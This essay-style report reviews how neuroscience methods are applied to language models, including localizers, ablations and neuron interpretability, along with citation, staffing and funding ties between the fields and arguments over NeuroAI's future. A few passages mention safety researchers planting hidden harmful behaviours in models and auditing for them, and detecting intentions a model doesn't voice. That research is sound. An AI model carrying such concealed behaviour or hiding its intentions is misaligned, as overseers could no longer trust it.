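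They then plotted each transistor's switching against the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few had neat tuning curves, like those of visual neurons, although none of the examples they showed was directly involved in setting brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings. A standard test of influence between brain regions, based on whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future, found some real connections and missed others. When they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, one followed the chip's clock and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they don't explain how it computes.

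A computer science student could explain the chip better than these analyses did. Jonas and Kording concluded that more data alone won't be enough for neuroscience, since they had complete data on the chip, and that neuroscientists should first try their methods on systems they already understand. They accept that brains differ from processors in many ways. For example, a chip can fail completely when one transistor is missing, while brains can often compensate for damage. They also point out that their experiment used games, which engage many functions at once, and that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single sum.

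Researchers have full access to a language model and can switch off any unit to see what stops working, but they will learn little unless the test isolates one ability.

### Looking for language units

Neuroscientists find the brain areas involved in an ability with a localizer, a brief test that compares brain activity in two conditions differing mainly in one respect. To find a person's language areas, they scan the brain while the person reads or hears sentences and strings of made-up words, then select the areas that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave this test to 18 language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each twelve words long. In each model, they selected the 1% of units that responded most selectively to sentences. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 131,072 units, from 32 blocks with 4,096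 outputs each.

They switched these units off in ten models. Given "The quick brown fox", the intact models continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral repeated the word "fool", and the others produced similar nonsense. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units usually changed nothing. Removing only one language unit in 800 harmed performance on grammar tests. The units also responded to scrambled sentences and grammatical nonsense roughly as the brain's language areas do, and responded less to arithmetic and computer code.

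Martin Schrimpf, who led the work, compared the damaged models to people who lose language after a stroke but keep their other abilities. But he told his university, EPFL (2025), that the team had not tested whether the models kept theirs. The same method worked poorly for other abilities. Localizers for reasoning found units that mattered for difficult problems in only three of the ten models, and localizers for understanding other people's beliefs found units that mattered in only four.

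Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, found an even weaker result in 16 models. Their social test compared stories about someone's outdated belief with stories about an outdated photograph. Switching off the units it picked out did no more damage to social reasoning than switching off random units. Switching off the units from the mathematics test did more damage to social reasoning. Schrimpf also co-authored this study. As with the microprocessor, a unit can be very active during a task and contribute little to it.

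Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used a method that no one can apply to a brain. They wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. If a neuron's activity is 2.0 on the first problem and 0.5 on the second, and each unit of activity raises the first answer's score relative to the second's by 0.4, then the neuron contributes about 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 to the difference in scores. Backpropagation computes the effect per unit of activity for every neuron at once.

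They did this for 46 tasks in six models and kept the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain.

| Neurons switched off | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall in accuracy on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
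| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Schrimpf's comparison lacked this evidence. Models without their language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before, and models without their physical reasoning neurons wrote fluent sentences with wrong conclusions. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the split between language and everything else, so differences in vocabulary between the tasks probably don't explain the result.

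Han and colleagues treat this as convergence. One theory is that brains specialise to save energy, but training doesn't penalise a language model for using more neurons, so specialisation can arise without that pressure. I think that inference is sound. Their wider suggestion, that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, is weaker, because language models learn from text written by people whose brains are already divided in this way. The modules are also loose, since the neurons for two tasks overlapped by only 12.9% on average even within one domain, compared with 3.0% across domains.

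Localizers can still answer narrower questions about a model. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues applied one to 67 grammatical patterns in seven models and found that different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, rely on shared units.

### The return to single neurons

Neuroscientists used to joke about a "grandmother cell" that would fire only at the sight of one's grandmother. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported something close to it in epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. One neuron responded to many different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other people. Another responded to Halle Berry, including her written name. In 2021 Cammarata and other researchers at OpenAI found similar neurons in a network trained on pictures and captions. One responded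 to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the word "spider".

Neurons that respond to only one kind of thing seemed to be exceptions. The best-known counterexample, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the 2023 Anthropic study, the rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater had no idea what it did. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to address this problem.

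In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence. When he retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements to its design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. He estimates that, when positive and negative activity are counted separately, about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs.

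He thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's role expands during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would call the neuron incoherent.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, a seemingly arbitrary mixture, but in both cases it adds the word "John".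 In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Since Hubel and Wiesel, neuroscientists have mostly described a neuron by what makes it fire, because they can seldom trace how its spikes affect other cells. The "John" neuron shows how misleading such a description can be, even for a neuron with a simple function.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, is the most thorough test of whether descriptions of neurons are accurate. AI agents wrote a description of what each neuron does. Another model, given only the description, could tell passages where the neuron would fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The same model could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Bashivan's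 team did much the same when they designed images to drive neurons in monkeys' V4.

Tigges and colleagues also silenced the weakest 92.2% of the activity in one model's specialised neurons, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the test on 23 models, holding the rise at 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. No one could follow an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if every part had a clear label.

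*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another objection, that the results depend on the text used for testing. People want to interpret models partly to predict how they will behave in unfamiliar situations, which ordinary text may not contain. Cammarata warns that his 90% figure depends on how strongly a neuron must fire to count and on what counts as one job. I find the case against arbitrary mixing persuasive, but it concerns a model's parts, and most of the work of explaining a model is finding out how those parts combine.

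Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons, used as they are, detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, and that they steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely, towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't put into words.

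### An appeal to neuroscientists

In 2026 Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked neuroscientists for help in a keynote by video link at Cosyne, the main conference on computational neuroscience. He asked the organisers not to post the talk online, so the fullest public description is one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). According to this account, Olah argued that language models are made of neurons, as brains are, but are far easier to study, so if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand the brain. He also said that there were "two to three years" left to influence how AI turns out.

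The audience at Olah's talk applauded an openly hostile question, and people joked about the talk in the conference chat. The attendee agreed with Olah's technical points but thought he had misjudged his listeners. A decade ago, someone fascinated by intelligence in general might have gone into neuroscience. Many such people have since moved to AI, which has far more money, and those who remain tend to care about animals and brains for their own sake. One person's impressions of one evening are weak evidence about a whole field, but they suggest why fields that share a method don't necessarily work together.

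Neuroscientists who use language models often call them model organisms, as Jonas and Kording called their chip. Toneva, in *How AI models are being repurposed as tools to study the human brain*, points out that engineers built these models for practical tasks, without trying to copy the brain's anatomy or its biological limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), philosophers ask what justifies the choice of a particular organism. For a mouse or a fly, much of the justification is shared ancestry, which gives biologists reason to expect that a mechanism found in one animal exists in another. A language model shares no ancestor with a brain, so researchers have to establish the resemblance separately for each ability.

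AI safety researchers use the term "model organism" differently, as *On model organisms* discusses. They often mean a language model that they have deliberately given a property, such as a hidden harmful behaviour, so that they can study it. Shone and Dunlap used such models to test whether neurons help an auditor find planted behaviours, and found that they did. Planting the behaviour gives researchers a known answer to check their methods against, which is also why Jonas and Kording used a microprocessor.

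## How closely the two fields work, measured by citations, people and funding

Brain research and computing were close from the start. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of EDVAC, an early computer, had a chapter on how far the machine resembled a brain. According to an essay in The Transmitter, the only work he cited was the 1943 paper by McCulloch and Pitts. Eighty years later, neuroscientists use more AI than ever, but they and the people who build neural networks mostly go to different conferences and work for different employers.

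### One conference, then two

In the 1980s, the field of neural networks was small enough for many of its leading researchers to meet at one ski resort. The Transmitter's history of the Cosyne conference describes an invitation-only meeting at Snowbird in 1988, whose guests included Geoffrey Hinton, John Hopfield, Yann LeCun and Terrence Sejnowski. Most of the core group had trained in physics, computer science or engineering.

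Edward Posner and Yaser Abu-Mostafa of the California Institute of Technology ran the first conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), an open meeting, in 1987. About 600 people attended, including engineers, mathematicians and biologists, according to Caltech Magazine's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*. Abu-Mostafa writes on a Caltech web page that he invited Carver Mead and Sejnowski to speak first, to cover the engineering and biological sides of neural networks. ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 1987* lists 90 papers. In one, Gerald Tesauro and Sejnowski described a network that learned backgammon. In another, James Bower and Matthew Wilson simulated the part of the cortex that handles smell. Tesauro later wrote TD-Gammon, and Wilson later recorded replay in the hippocampus of sleeping rats.

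In 2001 the NIPS conference still had the subtitle "Natural and Synthetic", and its announcement listed neuroscientists and cognitive scientists among the participants (NIPS, 2001). Anthony Zador and Alexandre Pouget co-founded Cosyne, a meeting for computational neuroscientists, around 2004. In a debate at its 2024 anniversary meeting, recorded in Brain Inspired's *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel* (2024), Pouget said the founders had wanted to bring a lot of machine learning into neuroscience and had succeeded. But neuroscientists still went to NIPS, now called NeurIPS, while few AI researchers came to Cosyne. He called the relationship a "one way highway" that had been busy for 30 years.

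Cosyne began well before the boom in deep learning, so the boom didn't cause the split, though it has made the two meetings very unequal in size. NeurIPS had 1,354 attendees in 2010, 8,008 in 2017 and about 26,400 in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025). If 600 neuroscientists went in 2025, as many people as attended the entire 1987 meeting, they would be about 2% of attendees. Neuroscience still has a place at NeurIPS. One of the six invited speakers in 2025, Andrew Saxe, is a theoretical neuroscientist, and the Sejnowski–Hinton Prize went to the 2016 paper on feedback alignment.

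### AI in the neuroscience journals

Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, measured how far AI had spread through neuroscience. They took papers published in 421 peer-reviewed journals between 1970 and 2019, kept those with at least ten references and ten citations, and counted a paper as AI-related if its title or abstract contained a word from a list of AI terms. Of the 855,691 papers, 26,374 (about 3%) were AI-related. The share rose slowly at the end of the 1980s, levelled off around 1995, climbed quickly from 2007 and peaked at about 10% at the end of the period.

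These figures count papers that advertise AI, so they can miss papers that use it. For example, a study that tracked mice with DeepLabCut may not mention the program in its abstract. The journal list also includes some work that has little to do with brains. One journal on it is *Neurocomputing*, which one of the list's two source databases classifies only under computer science. The journal with the highest share of AI papers, *Evolutionary Intelligence*, covers optimisation methods. About a third of all the AI papers appeared in 23 journals.

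The team also looked at who wrote the papers. Of 886,074 scientists with at least three papers, 188,325 (about a fifth) had published something AI-related. Nearly all of these were occasional users with biomedical backgrounds similar to their colleagues'. Only 5,400 people had AI in at least half of their papers, and most of them had started out in fields such as computer science and engineering. Fewer than half of the 5,400 had ever published in a core neuroscience field, compared with 78% of the occasional users.

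To find out whether the AI users worked with other neuroscientists, Fontaine and colleagues counted the co-authorships between the two groups in each year. They then shuffled the network of co-authors at random 100 times, keeping each person's number of collaborations the same, and compared the real count with the shuffled ones:

score = (real links − average shuffled links) / spread of the shuffled links

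Suppose the shuffled networks average 1,000 links between the groups, with a standard deviation of 50, and the real network has 800. The score is then −4, meaning far fewer collaborations than chance would produce. The actual score was below zero throughout. It fell steadily until the 1990s, fell more steeply until about 2015, and then began to rise.

The two groups do keep apart, but the evidence that they moved further apart is weaker. If the network in the example grew to four times its size and nobody's preferences changed, the shuffled average would rise to 4,000 and the real count to 3,200. The spread would only double, to about 100, so the score would drop to −8. Neuroscience grew a great deal between 1970 and 2015, and some of the apparent isolation may come from that growth. The fields that cite AI papers and the fields that cite other neuroscience papers have also become more alike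 since 1988, so ideas may move between fields more easily than people do.

### Where AI papers find their readers

In *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, Fontaine (2025) used the same papers to study whether AI work in one part of neuroscience reaches the others. He used a language model to place the papers on a two-dimensional map, where papers with similarly worded titles and abstracts sit close together. Three of the map's nine regions hold 83% of the AI papers: brain networks and neurological disorders (36%), the biological mechanisms of the nervous system (24%) and the mathematics of artificial neural networks (23%).

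Fontaine measured a paper's reach by how far its citing papers lie from it on the map. If two papers cite it, at distances of 3 and 4, their typical distance is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5. Dividing by the distance to the furthest paper on the map, say 10, gives a reach of 0.35. Since the 1990s, AI papers have mostly had a shorter reach than other papers, and it dropped sharply between 2014 and 2016, as deep learning was spreading through the sciences. Most citations to AI work came from its own region or a neighbouring one, except in a few very small regions.

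The distances are rough, because a paper kept on average only about 11 of its 100 nearest neighbours when Fontaine flattened the lists into a map. But the short reach of AI papers is still plausible. A network trained to predict the course of Alzheimer's disease can't predict Parkinson's disease, so Parkinson's researchers have little reason to cite it.

He also tracked the position of AI terms within the web of concepts that each region's papers share, and found that in nearly every region they had moved from the centre towards the edge. In the region on the mathematics of neural networks, their score fell from 1, the very core, in 1983 to 0.34 in 2020. Fontaine concludes that AI in neuroscience is a method that people can apply almost anywhere but that seldom supplies new concepts. That description fits a program that traces neurons or tracks paws, but not the reward prediction error, a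 concept from machine learning that reorganised the study of dopamine.

### Counting in the other direction

There seems to be no matching study of how often machine learning papers cite neuroscience. The nearest is *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which traced AI's citations from the 1950s onwards. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones cite mostly mathematics and computer science. A summary on co-author Rahwan's website, titled *evolution of AI*, mentions a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". Frank's *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* adds that company laboratories have overtaken universities as the hubs of AI research.

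Narrower studies have similar findings. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) found that papers on language processing increasingly cite computer science. It also found that they cite mathematics more than psychology, although psychologists cite them more than mathematicians do. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that AI papers funded by large technology companies are also more insular.

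These findings suggest that AI researchers read less outside their own field than they used to. But psychology isn't neuroscience, and these studies can't show whether machine learning takes less from brain research than it gives, or whether it ever took much. Researchers have measured citations between neuroscience and machine learning in only one direction. To measure the other, they would have to include conference proceedings, which Fontaine's team left out and where machine learning publishes much of its work. They would also have to adjust for the size of each field. For example, if 20,000 of neuroscientists' 2 million references a year were to machine learning, and 5,000 of machine learning researchers' 1 million were to neuroscience, the raw counts would differ by a factor of four but the rates by only a factor of two.

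Even a perfect count of citations would miss some influences and include others that never happened, because researchers can change their account of where a technique came from, as DeepMind's did with experience replay.

### What neuroscientists report

In November 2025 The Transmitter published a set of surveys and analyses of neuroscience. In its *The State of Neuroscience* (2025), AI and deep learning were prominent among the tools respondents called the most transformative of the past five years, followed by genetic tools for controlling circuits. When asked about the fastest-growing areas, many respondents named computational neuroscience or NeuroAI. In its *What are the fastest-growing areas in neuroscience*, Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa began his answer, "I'm sure everybody says this, but it is AI". These are selected answers from people who chose to respond, reported without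 percentages, so they are better evidence of enthusiasm than of use.

The Transmitter's *Putting 50 years of neuroscience on the map* (2025) analysed nearly 350,000 abstracts, in which "deep learning" first appeared in 2014. By 2024 it was in 1.5% of them, compared with 6.2% for Alzheimer's disease. That share is well below the 10% that Fontaine's team found for 2019, partly because it covers one term instead of a long list.

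The two most-cited papers in The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years* (2025) describe DeepMind programs that mastered the board game Go. Both have Demis Hassabis as last author, and neither is a study of the brain. The list draws on 12 journals, some of which publish every kind of science. The compilers used a language model to screen out papers unrelated to neuroscience, then checked the results by hand, and the Go papers passed both checks. The list therefore mainly shows how blurred the border between the two fields has become, rather than AI's dominance.

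### DeepMind and the move into industry

DeepMind was the best-known attempt to build AI by studying the brain. The Google DeepMind website lists neuroscience directly after machine learning among the fields the company combined when it started in 2010. The distributional dopamine study and elastic weight consolidation both came from that combination. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

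At the Cosyne panel a year later, Pouget said that the word in London was that neuroscientists shouldn't bother applying. Kim Stachenfeld, a DeepMind researcher also on the panel, agreed that neuroscience there was "shrinking a lot" but said it was "not entirely dead". Many of the company's neuroscientists had switched to machine learning, including language models. Some were studying language models with the methods of cognitive science. Others, including Stachenfeld and Zeb Kurth-Nelson, were using AI to answer questions about the brain, often with outside collaborators. The original team had wanted to understand the brain in order to build AI, but by 2024 those who remained were mostly using AI to understand the brain. This is one insider's account, but Stachenfeld gave it in front of colleagues and against her own interest.

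In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) describes a company under pressure from late models and departing researchers. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, DeepMind also dissolved the group behind its Nobel-winning program for predicting protein shapes. Hassabis, who wrote his thesis on the hippocampus, might yet revive the neuroscience programme, but the commercial pressure makes that less likely.

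Pouget also said that four members of his own laboratory had gone to OpenAI, where they did no neuroscience. Eva Dyer, who came to neuroscience from machine learning, said that AI researchers used to ask her how the brain solved certain problems, but that fewer had done so in the previous two years. People also move the other way. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) reports that over five decades, more neuroscientists have come from mathematics and physics and fewer from psychology and philosophy. Neuroscience therefore recruits people with skills AI companies want, and has to compete with those companies to keep them.

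Researchers who stay in touch across the two fields don't always work at the same level of abstraction. Chance, Aimone and colleagues (2020) observe in *Crossing the Cleft* that recent AI has more in common with psychology than with neuroscience, because it deals with abstract functions while neuroscience has been moving towards detailed mechanisms. For example, an engineer who wants to know what memory is for may get an answer about which cells connect to which.

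### Money and institutes for NeuroAI

The word "NeuroAI" was almost unheard of until about 2019, but the field now has its own meetings and some funding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held a two-day NeuroAI workshop in November 2024 that drew nearly 2,000 attendees, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI*. *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* reviews the workshop's talks, which ranged from computing with astrocytes (brain cells that aren't neurons) to language models as models of the brain. A symposium at Harvard's Kempner Institute drew more than 1,000 people from 37 countries, according to Harvard Gazette's *NeuroAI takes the stage at Kempner Institute symposium*. The National Science Foundation supports an institute for artificial and natural intelligence at Columbia University. Its director, Richard Zemel, is a computer scientist,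 and Columbia's Zuckerman Institute also houses neuroscientists who work on NeuroAI. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory runs a two-year programme for people who want to be, in Zador's word, "bilingual".

Companies account for little of the published work. The Emerging Technology Observatory counted English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 that combine AI and neuroscience. Harvard had 230, Nvidia had 15 and DeepMind had 9. United Imaging Healthcare, a Chinese maker of medical scanners, had the most of any company, with 52, which suggests that much of this work is the analysis of brain images.

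Neuroscience as a whole receives much more public money. The Transmitter's special report puts NIH funding for neuroscience-related projects at $4.2 billion in 2008 and $10.5 billion in 2024, without separating out NeuroAI. At the Cosyne panel, Pouget asked what a public funder should do with $100 million. He doubted that neuroscience would produce the next wave of AI, and thought it would be better to pay AI researchers to work on neuroscience. Zador replied that the money would pay to train one large language model.

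Neuroscientists depend heavily on that public money. The 33 neuroscientists The Transmitter asked about funding said that about 60% of theirs came from governments. Since then, US agencies have cancelled grants and awarded fewer new ones. Most respondents to another Transmitter survey expect the US scientific workforce to shrink, and some expect research and staff to move from universities to companies.

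## Which direction of influence will dominate in the coming decades

The case for more public spending on NeuroAI depends on a prediction that AI will again need ideas from brain research. Pouget doubted this at the Cosyne panel, and others share his doubt. The most capable AI systems use little from recent neuroscience, while neuroscientists rely on AI more every year. People who expect neuroscience to matter more to AI in future point to what brains still do better than AI.

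### The only existing proof

Hassabis and colleagues argue that there are a vast number of ways to build an intelligent machine, and that probably very few of them work. Because the human brain is the only proof that any of them does, they think engineers should study it closely.

That argument was stronger in 2017 than it is now. Engineers have since built systems that write software and solve open problems in mathematics, mostly by enlarging a design that looks little like a brain, so working designs may be less rare than Hassabis and colleagues supposed. But the new systems may still lack something important. Most advocates of NeuroAI now argue this, and they look for what is missing among the abilities people share with other animals.

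### A Turing test for beavers

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposed an "embodied Turing test" for artificial animals. A robot or simulated animal passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build dams, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and flies and work up to primates, using the recordings and body measurements that neuroscientists already have for each species.

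The 27 signatories included Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Pouget. They followed the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, that works only because much older skills of perception and movement support it. They reasoned that if engineers could match a mouse's abilities, the remaining step to human intelligence would be fairly small.

AI then developed in the opposite order. Language models learned to reason about mathematics and law without first acquiring a mouse's skills. So abstract ability doesn't have to depend on bodily skill, at least when a machine can learn from text written by people with bodies. The test is still a good measure of what robots can't do, but the claim that it is the main route to general intelligence is now much weaker.

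Some researchers still make a version of that claim. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. The same reasoning could have led a nineteenth-century observer to conclude that powered flight requires flapping wings, which aeroplanes later disproved.

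### Clearing the dinner table

Fellous and colleagues reported on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 for about seventy researchers and programme managers. In a shorter paper from the same workshop, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) name three gaps that they think scaling alone is unlikely to close: AI struggles with the physical world, doesn't keep learning as animals do, and uses too much energy and data.

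Their example of the physical gap, in a draft dated 1 October 2026, is that AI "cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes". Nearly four months earlier, *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) had described a robot in a model apartment in Wuhan that fetched and heated food, cleared the table and loaded a dishwasher. The maker had also begun testing a first batch of 100 robots in homes.

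People in San Francisco can hire a humanoid robot from Tau Robotics for $30 an hour to vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (August 2026) reports that the pilot is open to 1,000 households and that experts expect wider adoption to take years. In September, Adcock (2026), the chief executive of the robot maker Figure, announced that its robot had worked in 30 rented homes without any new training and posted four hours of video, though a company's own video can't establish how often its robots fail.

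The workshop paper's example was therefore out of date about what robots can do, though not about what they can do reliably in an ordinary home. Figure's robot runs on a large neural network. If training such networks keeps closing the gap, robotics may develop as language processing did, with little help from neuroscience.

The workshop paper does offer robot builders some specific ideas, such as separating fast, safe reactions from slow, flexible ones. When a person's head turns, a reflex moves the eyes the other way within about 10 milliseconds, too quickly for the cortex to take part. New glasses make the reflex wrong by a constant factor. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, detects the error and corrects the reflex over hours or days. Another structure then stores the new setting, which leaves the cerebellum free to learn something else. A robot could similarly have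 lower layers with mathematical safety guarantees and upper layers that learn. Engineers could build such a robot with and without the transfer of learned settings and measure the difference. But layered control isn't new to robotics. Rodney Brooks described a version in 1986.

### Learning after release

The learning gap has held up better. A doctor keeps learning from patients, but most AI systems' weights stop changing when training ends. Zador and his co-authors describe a program for reading medical scans that does worse at a second hospital with different scanners and can't correct itself. They regard longer inputs and document searches as workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning".

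Brains can learn new things without overwriting most of what they already know, an ability that no widely used AI system fully matches. Neuroscientists explain it with the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex learns slowly. The theory has been available since 1995, and it came partly from the failures of artificial networks. Engineers know the general idea but lack a version that works in a network with billions of weights.

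Neuroscience could still help machine learning with details, such as how the brain chooses which events to replay and how chemicals like dopamine, noradrenaline and acetylcholine determine when and how much a synapse changes. Standard training is less selective because it applies one rule to every weight.

### Twenty watts and a hundred million words

According to the workshop paper, training a frontier language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours (50 million kilowatt-hours) of electricity, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. At that rate, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours by the age of 20, so the electricity for one training run could power about 14,000 brains from birth to 20. The 2022 paper's figure for GPT-3 was over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough for about 285 brains, so the energy for one training run has grown roughly fiftyfold.

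The gap is just as large for text. If a child hears 100 million words in ten years and a model trains on a trillion, the model has had 10,000 times as many words.

These figures show that a physical system, the brain, can learn a language, and much else, with far less energy and text than current models use. Engineers still can't build a system that does this.

But they are a poor measure of how wasteful AI is. Engineers train a model once and then copy it, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. If 100 million people use the model, training takes 0.5 kilowatt-hours per person, about as much as one brain uses in a day, although running the model takes more energy. The child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody counts the energy that took. Children learn from sight, sound and touch as well as words, while the model learns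 many languages, several kinds of computer code and a lot of law.

The ratios also don't show which feature of the brain makes the difference. Zador and his co-authors attribute it mainly to hardware. Conventional computers keep memory and processing apart, and moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic. The brain stores and processes information in the same place, and few of its neurons fire at any moment. For a layer connecting 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs, a standard chip performs a million multiplications. If only 2% of the inputs are active, a chip that can skip the rest performs 20,000. Intel's Loihi 2 chip works on this principle, but large savings require algorithms written for such hardware.

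Saving energy is probably the clearest practical reason to copy the brain. But chip companies have their own reasons to bring memory and processing together, as the brain does, and they may do so without input from neuroscientists.

### What brains find rewarding

Adam Marblestone, who used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs Convergent Research, thinks AI researchers have neglected a different part of the brain. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he says that machine learning researchers prefer mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next word. Evolution may have given the brain many specific goals instead, for different areas and stages of development, which could partly explain why children learn so much from so little.

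He draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into two systems. A learning system, which includes the cortex, starts with little knowledge of the world. A steering system, in older areas such as the brainstem and hypothalamus, provides innate reactions and rewards. The theory has to explain how innate rewards become attached to things that our ancestors never encountered.

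In Marblestone's example, an innate circuit makes a person flinch when a spider, or anything else small and dark, scurries towards them. Part of the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear, learns to predict the flinch a moment in advance from activity in the cortex. Because the cortex also represents the word "spider", the predictor comes to respond to the word as well. Learning thus extends the innate rule from one crude situation to everything the person associates with it.

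The theory would also explain how such a small genome can build such a capable brain. The human genome is about three billion DNA letters long, which is less than a gigabyte, and much of it serves tasks that every cell has to perform. It couldn't store the strengths of all the brain's connections, but it could store a thousand short rules about what to seek and avoid. Marblestone also cites surveys of mouse brain cells that found many more unusual cell types in the steering areas than in the cortex. This fits the theory, because genes probably need distinct cell types to wire a specific circuit without learning. The evidence is indirect, though, since the variety of cell types doesn't reveal what the circuits do.

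Marblestone presents this as a hunch, and says he hasn't really worked on AI since language models took off. He also accepts that language models learned language without the social instincts that help children, such as seeking eye contact. A system that already has a language model's knowledge may need few innate drives to become more capable.

Byrnes worries that a machine needs far fewer innate drives to be clever than to have anything like human ethics and social instincts. If he is right, neuroscience could matter more for making AI safe than for making it powerful, which may be the best reason to study the steering system. The idea remains untested because nobody has yet trained a large model with rewards copied from that system.

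### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped create temporal-difference learning, made the best-known argument against building human insight into AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that can use more computation win in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He argues that researchers who build in their own understanding do better at first, but their systems reach a limit and sometimes hold back further progress.

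The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

This history is much stronger evidence against building in particular ideas about how minds work, such as modules for space, objects or other people, than against taking a general learning method from the brain. Sutton wants engineers to build in only the methods that can find and capture the world's complexity, and learning is one of the two he recommends. He also says modern vision networks keep "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and convolution came partly from physiology.

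Marblestone's proposal is a harder case. Evolved rewards seem to be a long list of special rules, which Sutton would presumably want to avoid, but they specify what is worth learning and leave the learning itself to a general method.

Sutton's argument also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. If the supply of electricity or chips limits computation, a more efficient method could outperform one that uses more computation.

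### The transformer and the word "attention"

Recent history supports Sutton. According to an essay in The Transmitter, brain-inspired recurrent networks seemed the best approach to speech and language a decade ago. They read a text one step at a time, so during training an error at the end must pass back through every step. If each step multiplies the error by 0.9, only about 0.003 percent of it remains after 100 steps, and the early words have almost no influence on what the network learns.

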